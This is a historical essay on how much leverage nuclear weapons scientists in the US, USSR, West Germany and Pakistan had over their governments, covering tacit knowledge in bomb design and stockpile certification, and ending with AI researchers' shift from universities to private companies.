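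People at the laboratories and contractors had more power to delay the program than professors did, and much more to lose. A professor who refused SDI money kept a salary and could apply for other grants. An employee at a weapons laboratory usually had little say over who paid for a project, so signing the pledge might have meant promising to resign. Critics there instead wrote to Congress, which didn't require them to stop work. *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress*, dated 19 June 1986 and signed by current and former staff of government and industrial laboratories, expressed serious concerns about SDI and asked Congress to limit it to exploratory research. By October, more than 2,000 people had signed.

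Companies had reasons to keep the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) going. The Los Angeles Times' *SDI Firms Swell Election Coffers* reported that defense contractors' political committees gave $6 million to members of Congress who supported it.

SDI grew more slowly than Reagan wanted. Pentagon spending on it rose from $1.4 billion in 1985 to $2.7 billion in 1986 and $3.2 billion in 1987, according to figures Hale (1987) gave Congress on behalf of the Congressional Budget Office. The Los Angeles Times article *‘Star Wars’ May Harm Economy, Research Group Says* reported that the administration sought $5.7 billion for 1988, including the Energy Department's share, and that congressional negotiators agreed on $3.9 billion. John Kogut, one of the Illinois organisers, had said he hoped to slow SDI's growth until Congress reconsidered it, and the result was close to that.

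The boycott may have made members of Congress more sceptical, but they had other reasons to cut SDI's budget. The government was running large deficits, and in 1987 an American Physical Society panel reported that it would be at least a decade before anyone could decide whether directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, would work. Gwynne noted in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that the findings cast doubt on plans to move quickly to a simple early system. The budget figures don't show how much the boycott contributed to the cuts.

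Another group of outsiders gained influence by doing work the government would not do. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' main nuclear test sites. The first instruments were running in Kazakhstan by July. The scientists who negotiated the agreement thought such networks could detect tests of one kiloton or less, well below the five kilotons the Geneva experts had discussed in 1958.

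Soviet leaders had long resisted inspections, but now they were letting American seismologists work beside their test site. Von Hippel, who helped start the project, writes that this excited congressional supporters of a test ban. These supporters pressed for negotiations over the objections of the weapons laboratories' directors, and in 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests.

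## Weapons scientists under other governments, 1945 to 1991

American scientists who lost an argument inside the government could take it to Congress or the newspapers, or go back to a university. Soviet scientists had no independent legislature or press to turn to, and the state was their only possible employer. Emerson's theory implies that this dependence should have left them with little power, even when Stalin badly wanted a bomb.

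### Kapitsa's quarrel with Beria

Pyotr Kapitsa, a low-temperature physicist, worked in Cambridge for 13 years until 1934, when Soviet officials refused to let him go back after a visit home. They gave him an institute in Moscow, and he sometimes used his value to the state to help others. After the secret police arrested the theorist Lev Landau in 1938, Kapitsa told the government that he had made discoveries about liquid helium and needed Landau to explain them. The police released Landau a year later, after Kapitsa vouched for him.

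In August 1945 Stalin put Lavrenti Beria, who had run the secret police, in charge of a crash program to build the bomb. Kapitsa and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, were the only scientists on its nine-member governing committee. Kapitsa soon began complaining to Stalin, and in a letter of 25 November he compared Beria to a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score (quoted in Kozhevnikov 1991, *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*). He proposed that administrators' orders should need a scientist's signature, and asked to leave the project because he had responsibility for it without the power to do things his way.

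Kapitsa did not object to a Soviet bomb, but he wanted a cheaper route than copying the Americans, with one person in command. Kozhevnikov suspects that Kapitsa had himself in mind and may have meant the threat to resign only as rhetoric. Some people in the West later mistook the threat for a moral stand against nuclear weapons.

Stalin let Kapitsa go in December. The project could manage without him because Kurchatov was pursuing several routes to the bomb at once and often had two groups working on the same task. Intelligence about the American bomb also reduced the need for original ideas, which were what he offered. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

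Beria wanted to arrest Kapitsa. According to The New York Review of Books, Stalin answered, "I will remove him for you, but don't you touch him." A hostile commission then condemned an industrial process Kapitsa had invented for making oxygen, and in August 1946 Stalin dismissed him from his institute. Kapitsa did small experiments at his country house until Stalin was dead and Beria was under arrest, and he became director of the institute again in 1955. His scientific reputation may have helped save his life, and Stalin may also have spared him to remind Beria who was in charge.

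### Why physics escaped the fate of genetics

In August 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, won official backing for his views. Geneticists lost their posts and laboratories. Sergei Vavilov, the physicist who headed the Academy of Sciences, carried out the measures against them, even though his brother, a leading geneticist, had died in prison five years earlier.

Physicists had reason to think they would be next. Ideologues had long attacked relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealist", that is, as treating the physical world as dependent on the mind. Officials planned a national physics conference for March 1949. Kozhevnikov describes the preparations as turning into a revolt by university physicists, especially in Moscow, against their more powerful rivals in the Academy. Landau could expect severe criticism, and Kapitsa was on a list of "cosmopolites", people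 accused of bowing to foreign science. But the organisers postponed the conference and never held it.

In one version of a popular story, Beria suggested purging the two theories, Kurchatov replied that the bomb's design relied on both, and Stalin had the conference cancelled. Kowalski repeated this version on a physics mailing list after hearing it from a colleague, who had heard it from Kurchatov's deputy, Igor Golovin. Kozhevnikov, who used the conference's archives, writes only that Kurchatov probably intervened. *The nuclear shield in the ’thirty-year war’ of physicists against ignorant criticism* (1999) also links the physicists' long struggle with ideologues to the history of Soviet nuclear weapons.

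The timing supports this explanation. In March 1949 the first test was five months away, and a purge of theorists could have delayed it. Genetics had no comparable project to protect it. The comparison is imperfect because Lysenko also promised Stalin bigger harvests, while the critics of quantum mechanics had no alternative way to build a bomb. The state's need for physicists probably saved their theories, but it gave them no say over what the government did with the weapon.

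The government also raised scientists' salaries several-fold after Hiroshima and watched physicists closely. In December 1957 the secret police, by then called the KGB, sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a 16-page report on Landau. The report, in the Bukovsky Archive's *19 December 1957** (KGB) Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017), records his admiration for the Hungarian rebels of 1956 and a decade of anti-Soviet remarks, but Landau kept his post.

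### Sakharov's objections to testing

Andrei Sakharov had a stronger position than Kapitsa because he was a principal designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. He worked at the Installation, a secret weapons city east of Moscow. According to *Patriotic Work* in the London Review of Books, his rewards included full membership of the Academy at 32 and being named Hero of Socialist Labour three times.

In 1957 Kurchatov asked Sakharov to write an article attacking the American "clean bomb", which its designers said would produce less fallout. Sakharov calculated that even a clean one-megaton explosion would create enough radioactive carbon to cause 6,600 deaths over the next 8,000 years, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. His argument applied to Soviet tests as well.

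During a Soviet pause in nuclear testing in 1958, Sakharov proposed ways to prolong it (memoirs, excerpted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2023). He wanted at least a year without tests, during which designers would change the devices awaiting trial so that the armed forces could in principle deploy them untested. Calculations and laboratory experiments would partly replace full-scale tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, resumed testing that autumn.

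The two superpowers then stopped testing again. In July 1961, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that he was ending the moratorium. Only Sakharov openly objected, arguing that new tests would achieve little technically and would damage international security. By Sakharov's account, as von Hippel quotes it, Khrushchev said he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Sakharov then helped prepare the tests, including the one on 30 October that produced the most powerful explosion ever made.

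In 1962 Sakharov tried to stop a nuclear test that he thought duplicated another. According to sakharov.space, an online biography, officials secretly moved the test to an earlier time so that he could not interfere. He wept at his desk when he found out. He stayed at the Installation because he believed his presence might be decisive in some future crisis.

The American Institute of Physics probably overstates Sakharov's role when it credits him with persuading Soviet leaders to accept the 1963 treaty, which allowed tests only underground. The limited ban was an American proposal, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given Khrushchev his own reasons to want an agreement. Sakharov may have helped by recommending a compromise when officials were ready for one. He had failed to sway them before they were ready, in 1958, 1961 and 1962, and he never tested whether they would give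 in if he stopped work.

### What his old importance still bought him

Sakharov lost his place in secret work in stages. According to Time's *Sakharov*, an excerpt from his memoirs, his minister, Efim Slavsky, demoted him in 1967 and cut his pay by nearly half. The government also refused to publish his article on missile defense. In 1968 he circulated an essay calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West. Yuli Khariton, the Installation's scientific head, passed on a request from the KGB chief, Yuri Andropov, that he withdraw it, and Sakharov refused. After the essay appeared abroad, Slavsky barred him from returning to the Installation.

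By then the state could do without him. Other designers knew how to build hydrogen bombs, and he had been working on peaceful uses of nuclear explosions.

Sakharov still got gentler treatment than many people who shared his views. A driver who mailed the essay to a friend spent three years in a labour camp, while Sakharov went back to research in Moscow. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, but officials would not let him leave the country to collect it because he knew state secrets from his weapons work.

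Sakharov protested against the invasion of Afghanistan, and in January 1980 the government exiled him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, and took away his awards. The draft decree in the Bukovsky Archive's *8 January 1980 (Pb 177/X) Sakharov* (2017) cites articles of the criminal code that he had supposedly broken, so the leaders thought they had grounds for a trial. According to The New York Sun's *What Andropov Knew*, Andropov advised against one because it would take two or three months, during which the West would campaign noisily on Sakharov's behalf. In 1986 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, let him return because it expected this to do less political damage than keeping him in Gorky.

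No need for his physics appears in either calculation. His weapons work had made him eminent enough for foreigners to notice his essay, and their attention protected him to some extent. It is hard to say how much of his safety came from his work on the bomb and how much from the Nobel Prize.

### The Göttingen eighteen

West German physicists could publicly refuse weapons work. Their government had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its soil. But Franz Josef Strauß, who became defense minister in October 1956, had hinted to physicists over wine that he wanted a national arsenal, according to Elisabeth Kraus in Physik Journal (2007).

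That November a group of them wrote to Strauß that none of them would help to produce such weapons. They also used their silence as leverage, offering to keep the letter confidential if the government gave a binding assurance that their fears were groundless (quoted in Kollert 2000). Strauß met them in January, threatened them with the treason law, and then said that the government also opposed a purely national arsenal but wanted a European one within NATO. The physicists left unconvinced and disagreed about whether to go public.

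On 5 April 1957, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer called tactical nuclear weapons a mere development of artillery. A week later 18 scientists, including Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, published the Göttingen declaration. They pointed out that one tactical bomb could destroy a small town, and urged West Germany to renounce all nuclear weapons. They wrote that none of them would take part in making, testing or using such weapons, but that they would keep working on peaceful atomic energy.

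Adenauer replied that their advice concerned foreign and military policy, not science. With an election five months away, he wanted to end the quarrel quickly, and on 17 April he met five of the signers. In a joint statement, the government repeated that it would not produce its own nuclear weapons and so had no reason to ask the scientists to work on any.

The declaration did not stop the plan it opposed. In early May the government secretly agreed to accept nuclear-capable launchers, with the warheads under American control. Adenauer won an absolute majority in September, and Strauß ordered the first launchers the following April, according to Krieger's *The Germans and the Nuclear Question* (1995). American laboratories made the warheads, so the government did not need the work the physicists had refused to do.

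Their refusal would have mattered more if West Germany had tried to build a bomb. Around the start of 1957, France secretly offered to develop warheads jointly, and German experts would have been useful for that work. *Physik und Verantwortung* (2007), a press release from the German Physical Society, says the debate contributed substantially to keeping the country from becoming a nuclear power. Krieger instead credits the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, which closed off that option with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. His explanation fits the dates better, since the government kept seeking a share in nuclear weapons for years after the declaration.

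Lorenz (2011), in *Protest of the physicists*, argues that the signers were motivated by the interests of nuclear research as well as moral responsibility, and that the declaration made them all more prominent. Many had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project, so a public refusal also helped to separate them from that past.

### A. Q. Khan's private network

Pakistan gave the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan far more freedom than Kapitsa or Sakharov had. In the early 1970s, Khan worked in the Netherlands for a company that helped develop centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copied designs and knowledge of the firms that supplied the parts.

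Khan did not want to work under Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, and in 1976 Bhutto gave him a separate project. His supplier contacts were as valuable as the designs, because Pakistan had to buy parts abroad without alerting foreign governments. This secrecy also made it hard for anyone to check what he bought and where it went. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. How much Pakistan's generals knew about these sales is still in dispute.

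Khan became easier to replace as his staff learned to run the centrifuges. The rival Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission had its own bomb designers and conducted Pakistan's first nuclear tests in May 1998. President Pervez Musharraf removed Khan from his laboratory in 2001 but kept him on as an adviser. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which soon gave up its nuclear weapons program and revealed where the equipment had come from.

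Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and said he had acted without authorisation. Musharraf pardoned him the next day and confined him to his house, where he remained for five years. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him. The government was probably lenient because he was a national hero and a trial might have revealed what officials had known. His technical skill probably mattered little. At his most powerful, he had used his position to get money and independence, which a government in a hurry could grant more easily than it could change its nuclear policy.

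### Scientists' contacts across borders

Scientists who could not persuade their own governments sometimes tried to reach opposing ones. In 1955 the Russell-Einstein Manifesto called on scientists around the world to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, helped recruit its signers. The first meeting took place in 1957 in Pugwash, a Nova Scotia village that gave its name to a lasting series of conferences. Pugwash working groups prepared technical ideas for treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

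A smaller Soviet-American group met under the Harvard chemist Paul Doty and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy. At these meetings and at Pugwash, Americans argued that missile defenses would provoke the other side into building more missiles. Soviet leaders were at first reluctant to limit defenses, but agreed to do so in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Von Hippel cites a report crediting the informal talks, which Millionshchikov drafted that year, though he had helped run the talks and so had an interest in thinking they had worked.

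The seismic monitoring project of 1986 also began with a personal contact. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, but the Reagan administration refused to join him. That October, at a Copenhagen celebration of the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth, Gorbachev's adviser Evgeny Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that outsiders could verify the halt. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, won his organisation's support. The seismologist Charles Archambeau recruited a team from the University of California, San Diego, to monitor the test site in Kazakhstan.

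### Did the networks change policy?

The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that arms control spread through an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what to do about it. American scientists and strategists developed the theory that two hostile powers could both gain by limiting certain weapons. Some took it into government under Kennedy, and others passed it on to Soviet colleagues. Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that because the Soviet state was so centralised, few outsiders could reach its leaders, but a leader they did persuade could change policy quickly.

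Sceptics reply that leaders used the experts when it suited them. Khrushchev rejected Sakharov's advice on testing in 1961 and signed a test ban two years later. Gorbachev had already stopped testing when Velikhov looked for people to verify it, and a weak economy gave him good reason to want to spend less on the arms race. On this view, the scientists supplied respectable arguments for decisions that leaders would have made anyway.

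The missile defense treaty is harder for the sceptics to explain. A wish to save money does not explain why a government would limit one weapon rather than another, and Soviet leaders had long regarded defenses as harmless. Someone had to convince them that defenses could be dangerous, and the scientists were making that argument before the leaders changed their minds. But American officials were making it too, and the deployment of an American system gave Moscow a practical reason to negotiate. The meetings probably made the idea familiar sooner than diplomacy alone would have.

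The seismologists had something more tangible to offer because they could collect data that neither government was giving the other. But they needed Gorbachev's permission to enter Kazakhstan, and their work did not lead the Reagan administration to join the moratorium.

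## Tacit knowledge and the ageing of weapons programs

Weapons scientists usually lost bargaining power as their programs aged, as Sakharov and Khan both found once other people could do their work. An older program has tested designs, written records, working factories and younger staff, all of which make any one scientist quicker to replace. But governments could never replace their weapons scientists immediately, because some of the work depended on tacit knowledge.

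### What designers could not write down

In 1995 the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi published a study of tacit knowledge in bomb design. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes their definition of it as knowledge that people have not put into words or symbols and perhaps cannot. Such a skill can die out if nobody practises or teaches it, and anyone who needs it later has to work it out again.

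The study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), drew on interviews with nearly 50 current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, mostly Los Alamos and Livermore. Designers there used large computer programs, called codes, to predict how a bomb would explode. Interviewees thought even the best codes left out important physics. One said the codes explained at most 95% of what happened, and sometimes only half. Designers considered a prediction of a bomb's energy pretty good if it came within 25% of the measured figure.

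Weapons designers made up for weaknesses in their computer codes with what they called judgment, a feel for which parts of a code to trust, which approximations to make, and whether a change in temperature, age or manufacturing would matter. They acquired it over years of making predictions, seeing test results and having senior colleagues criticise their proposals. One designer tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design but failed because, the designer explained, "it's too dynamic."

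Interviewees said that a new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s and never more than 80. If half of them had left at once, the laboratories would have needed years to recover.

Production workers had tacit knowledge too. For one cruise missile warhead, they had to strip all the oxide from a metal surface before bonding another layer to it, and no instrument the laboratory tried could detect a clean surface as well as the human eye. Designers also had to decide whether nicks and scratches on finished parts mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon.

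Designers had a motive to stress how much their judgment mattered, because it was an argument against a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged this, but the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny that judgment mattered. Neither did the computer specialists, who had more reason to defend the codes. A bigger limitation is that almost all the interviewees had worked on compact modern warheads with little margin for error. Older, heavier bombs allowed more error, so a country that wanted only a simple bomb might need less judgment.

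### Copying someone else's bomb

The first bomb program had already shown that building a weapon took more than knowing the physics. The original plan for Los Alamos called for 43 people, including secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged it only slightly. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the unexpected work was engineering, such as shaping metals and explosives precisely.

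Later programs could start with what the Americans had learned. Yet MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology shows that no country that obtained written plans built a bomb much faster than the Manhattan Project did, which suggests that the plans were not sufficient.

| Program | Started | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Design help from an earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1952 | None |
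| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 | Stolen description and diagram of the American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 1957 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 1968 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 1967 | A few papers left by Soviet advisers |

Soviet designers decided to copy the American plutonium bomb from the material Klaus Fuchs had given them. Yuli Khariton asked for 70 people to start the design laboratory, and officials wanted to know why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. The stolen plans made his team confident that the design would work, but by his account they still had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The scientists had little manufacturing experience, so the project had to bring in senior engineers.

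More than 20 scientists from Britain's wartime mission to Los Alamos had come home, and some helped write a manual from memory. But each had worked on only part of the bomb, and none of them knew, for example, how to make a container that molten plutonium would not corrode. In 1944 officials had expected the whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the program had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

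These dates don't show how much of the time went into recovering tacit knowledge. Every country in the table also had to produce uranium or plutonium for its bomb, which was usually the largest part of the job, and some governments hurried more than others.

Iraq's program was a later test of whether a country could make up for missing tacit knowledge with purchases. From the mid-1970s, Iraq collected published research, obtained relevant software and bought specialised equipment from Western companies. It still had no bomb when international inspectors examined the program after the 1991 Gulf War, and a shortage of skilled staff had held back both uranium production and weapon design. But Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which probably deprived the program of its intended source of plutonium.

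### The Nth Country Experiment

An American experiment in the 1960s seems to contradict this evidence. Officials worried that another, as yet unknown country, the "Nth country", would get nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1964 Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the weapon had to be powerful enough to significantly affect a small country's foreign relations. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

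The physicists could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody could give away a secret through a facial expression. They could have finished a simple uranium bomb like the one used on Hiroshima much sooner, but they chose a plutonium implosion bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers later pointed out that a real government might have cared more about quick results.

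Livermore had planned for the experiment to take one year. Dobson and Selden completed a draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the experiment ended with a hypothetical test in April 1967. The laboratory eventually told them that their bomb would have worked, with an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima's. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck.

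Unlike the designers of 1943, the physicists knew that a bomb was possible, had two decades of published research, and could use Livermore's computers. James Frank, who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates.

They also had to produce only a design, and did not have to cast explosives, machine plutonium or find out why a part had failed. An appendix to their report estimated that plants to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. The country would also need explosives factories and machine shops. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, adds that it would need institutions capable of managing a large construction project.

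The experiment is therefore consistent with most of what MacKenzie and Spinardi found. By 1967 capable outsiders could design a basic bomb on paper, so theorists could no longer have delayed a government that wanted one by refusing to help. Engineers, production workers and the designers of more advanced weapons still could have. Dobson and Selden saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

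### How laboratories codified their knowledge

Laboratories made themselves less dependent on particular people through codification, which means turning know-how into documents, software, equipment or procedures that others can use. In weapons work this involved several steps:

1. Designers put the physics they understood into a computer code. This replaced calculations that people had done by hand during the war.
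2. They exploded test devices and adjusted the code to fit the measurements. A new code did not go into use until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests.
3. Manufacturers turned specialised equipment into standard products. A later program could buy a fast computer or a precision furnace without learning how to build one.
4. Production plants recorded how they made each part. Rocky Flats in Colorado made thousands of plutonium cores and documented the process in detail, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that its staff still use those records.
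5. Senior designers trained successors by working beside them and reviewing their designs.

Written records never capture all the knowledge needed to build a weapon. For years, weapons engineers told Congress and officials that specifications left gaps, which people in the plants learned to fill themselves. Records are also of little use if nobody can find them. Los Alamos recently introduced Terrier, an AI tool that searches more than two million classified documents. Its manager estimated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue everything the laboratory has written since the 1940s. But Terrier draws its answers from existing documents, so it cannot recover a skill that nobody described.

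Designers also kept creating new things to learn. The armed forces wanted smaller, lighter warheads, and the two laboratories competed to supply them. The resulting designs worked closer to the point of failure, where experienced judgment mattered most. A government could have reduced its dependence on designers by accepting simpler bombs.

### Fogbank and the loss of unpractised skills

The pause in testing from 1958 to 1961 was an early warning of what could happen when designers stopped practising. Some senior staff left, and those who remained relied more on their codes. One interviewee told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people began to believe the codes were absolutely true. After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that designers had severely underestimated how ageing affected many of the weapons.

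A better-known loss involved Fogbank, a secret material used in the submarine-launched W76 warhead. The government made it in the 1980s and stopped in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American warheads, decided to make more to extend the W76's life. By then it had dismantled the production facilities, except for a small pilot plant. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reported that the agency had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left.

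The agency built a new plant, but in March 2007 it found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

- $22 million to fix Fogbank production
- $23 million to develop an alternative material
- $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant ready while it waited

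Engineers found that they had made the new Fogbank too pure. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, citing a 2009 Los Alamos article, reports that the old material had contained an essential impurity. The original workers apparently had not known that it mattered, so rehiring them might not have solved the problem.

Lost knowledge was only part of the problem. The new plant opened about a year late because of an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules, a delay that GAO noted was almost exactly as long as the warhead's. The weapons agency had also cut work at the pilot plant and put off developing a substitute. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, argued that poor management contributed at least as much as the shortage of trained staff. It also suspected that Senator Jon Kyl would use the episode to argue for new weapons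 and facilities.

The $69 million was about 2% of the W76 program's estimated cost in 2009, so the government could easily afford to relearn the process. The former Fogbank workers had no leverage because they had already left and weren't asking for anything. If a few had stayed, they could have bargained in 2007, even though they were production staff unknown to politicians.

### Certifying weapons without testing them

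The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. Congress then required the Energy Department to maintain the weapons without nuclear tests, through a program called stockpile stewardship. Its scientists inspect ageing warheads, run computer models and carry out experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The laboratories use the results to certify that the weapons remain safe and reliable.

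Certification gave the directors of the weapons laboratories new leverage. A president could order an end to testing, but he needed their technical judgment to reassure Congress and the armed forces that the weapons would still work. In August 1995 President Clinton announced that he would seek a complete test ban, and said the directors had assured him that stewardship could maintain the weapons. He also said he was prepared to leave the treaty if his officials, with the directors' advice, could no longer certify a weapon essential to deterrence. The laboratories received a large research program.

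The directors' doubts also influenced the debate. When the Senate considered the treaty in October 1999, they testified that they could not guarantee stewardship would succeed. Opponents cited this testimony, and the Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48. The directors probably did not decide the outcome, since senators divided mainly by party and many doubted that the United States could detect cheating.

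A director who refuses to certify a weapon has limited leverage, because the government may find someone else who will sign. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 current and former leaders to discuss its future, and one predicted that plenty of people would certify untested weapons, especially if the designs were their own or they wanted to please someone in Washington. But a president who replaced a director for refusing would make the successor's signature less convincing.

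The number of people who have seen a design through to a nuclear explosion is shrinking. A designer who was 30 at the last US test in 1992 turned 64 in 2026. The laboratories have tried to compensate with better experiments. In September 2025 Los Alamos used a proton beam to take a rapid series of images of moving plutonium, its first such experiment at its proton-beam facility since 2007. The data help check the models behind certification, but they don't give younger scientists the experience of predicting a full explosion and finding out they were wrong.

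### Killing scientists

Governments that kill another country's scientists are betting that it can't quickly replace them. According to a count cited in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* (Frazier, 2025), states and other attackers have targeted more than 100 nuclear scientists since 1944. The figure includes people they captured, threatened or injured.

In December 1944 the United States sent an agent, Moe Berg, to hear Werner Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* (Rehman, 2025) recounts that Berg had orders to shoot Heisenberg if he gave any sign that Germany was close to a bomb. Heisenberg gave none, and Berg let him live. Killing him would have gained the Allies little, because Germany was nowhere near building a bomb.

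In 1980 someone beat Yahia El-Meshad, the head of Iraq's nuclear program, to death in a Paris hotel room. Iraq continued its program for another decade. His death may have slowed it, since Iraq had few skilled people, but we can't separate that effect from the effect of the bombing of Iraq's reactor a year later.

Attackers killed four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. In November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom some called Iran's Oppenheimer. Israel did not claim responsibility, but Rehman has little doubt that it was involved. Less than five months later, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, its highest level until then. Enrichment clearly did not depend on Fakhrizadeh. His death might still have hampered work on a weapon, which is much harder for outsiders to observe.

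Israel's strikes in June 2025 were a harsher test because they killed several leading scientists at once. Frazier puts the number at nine in one place and at least ten in another. When a program loses one expert, his colleagues can take over his work and train a successor, but losing a whole group may remove those colleagues too. Frazier argues that such killings can stall a country's progress, and Rehman describes them as a way to delay it, but neither estimates how long the delay lasts. Israel also bombed Iran's nuclear plants that month, so even a clear delay would not show how much the scientists' deaths contributed.

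### What determines replacement time

Replacement time depends on the slowest part of the work and on how much a program can do at once. Suppose a laboratory needs five years to train a designer and two to rebuild a workshop. Replacement takes five years if it can do both at once, but seven if the trainee cannot start until the workshop opens. Fogbank's managers had to wait for their plant to open before relearning the process, and its late opening left them half the time they had planned.

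Reproducing specialists' work takes longer if few people have done it, if they last did it long ago, if the specifications are demanding, or if only a forbidden or very expensive test can show whether a newcomer has got it right. A second laboratory saves the most time because its staff already do the work. Good records, commercial equipment and a willingness to accept a cruder product also help. So does knowing that the task is possible. Britain's 1952 test helped persuade France that it could build a bomb without being a superpower.

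The government controls most of these conditions, but scientists decide how willingly they teach. Weapons designers, unlike the craft unions that kept newcomers out of their trades, trained their successors as part of the job and so helped their employers manage without them.

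## AI research moves into private companies, 2012 to 2025

Many American weapons scientists worked for a university or a private firm. The University of California, for example, ran both Los Alamos and Livermore. But the government paid for their work, classified the results and was the only customer. Many AI researchers also started out in universities, often with public money, but from about 2012 large numbers of them moved to companies that competed to hire them. A researcher who objected to one employer's conduct could take the same skills to another, which few bomb designers could do.

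### From universities to companies

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin using a neural network, a program that learns from examples. Google bought their start-up the next year, and in late 2015 Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory.

Many other AI researchers also went to private companies. In 2004 about 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. US government agencies outside defense allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. Neil Thompson, who studied the shift, told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out.

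OpenAI's founders ran into the same problem. Sutskever described it when he testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another founder, brought against the company and lost at trial in 2026. He said the founders concluded in 2017 that further progress would need a very large computer. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," he testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $13 billion in it over the next few years.

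In 2025, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models and universities working alone produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95, so rivals who wanted to know how a model was made had a reason to hire the people who made it.

The number of new PhDs going into industry has levelled off. According to Stanford HAI's counts, 280 graduates in the United States and Canada took industry jobs in 2022 and 288 did in 2024. Industry's share of graduates who took jobs in industry, universities or government fell from 77% to 65% over the same period because the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145.

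These figures do not measure which researchers are most valuable. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a study of publication records, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry. After they left, their published research became less novel and less influential, though this could be because companies keep their best results secret.

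### Two kinds of employment

| | American weapons scientist during the Cold War | Researcher at a frontier AI company, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The government, often through a university or firm under contract | The company, with money from investors and many customers |
| Who owns the results? | Mostly the government; the 1946 Act barred patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons | The company |
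| Who can forbid publication? | The government, with criminal penalties | The company, mainly through employment contracts |
| May rivals hire you? | Another American weapons laboratory could, but it had the same customer and required a clearance | Yes in California, which voids most non-compete agreements; some other places allow them |
| What does leaving cost? | Access to secret work and its equipment | Shares not yet earned, and the company's compute |
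| Whom must a protest persuade? | Officials, the president or Congress | Executives and directors, who need investors and customers |

Moving to a university is harder for an AI researcher than it was for a bomb designer. Hans Bethe could return to Cornell after the war and remain a leading physicist because most physics research did not require weapons facilities. Few universities have enough compute for work on the largest AI models. Researchers who object to one company therefore have good alternatives at other companies, but their options are much poorer if they object to what all the companies are doing.

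Protesters at a company can also directly pressure its executives, who can drop a contract without asking Congress. But the government can then offer the contract to someone else.

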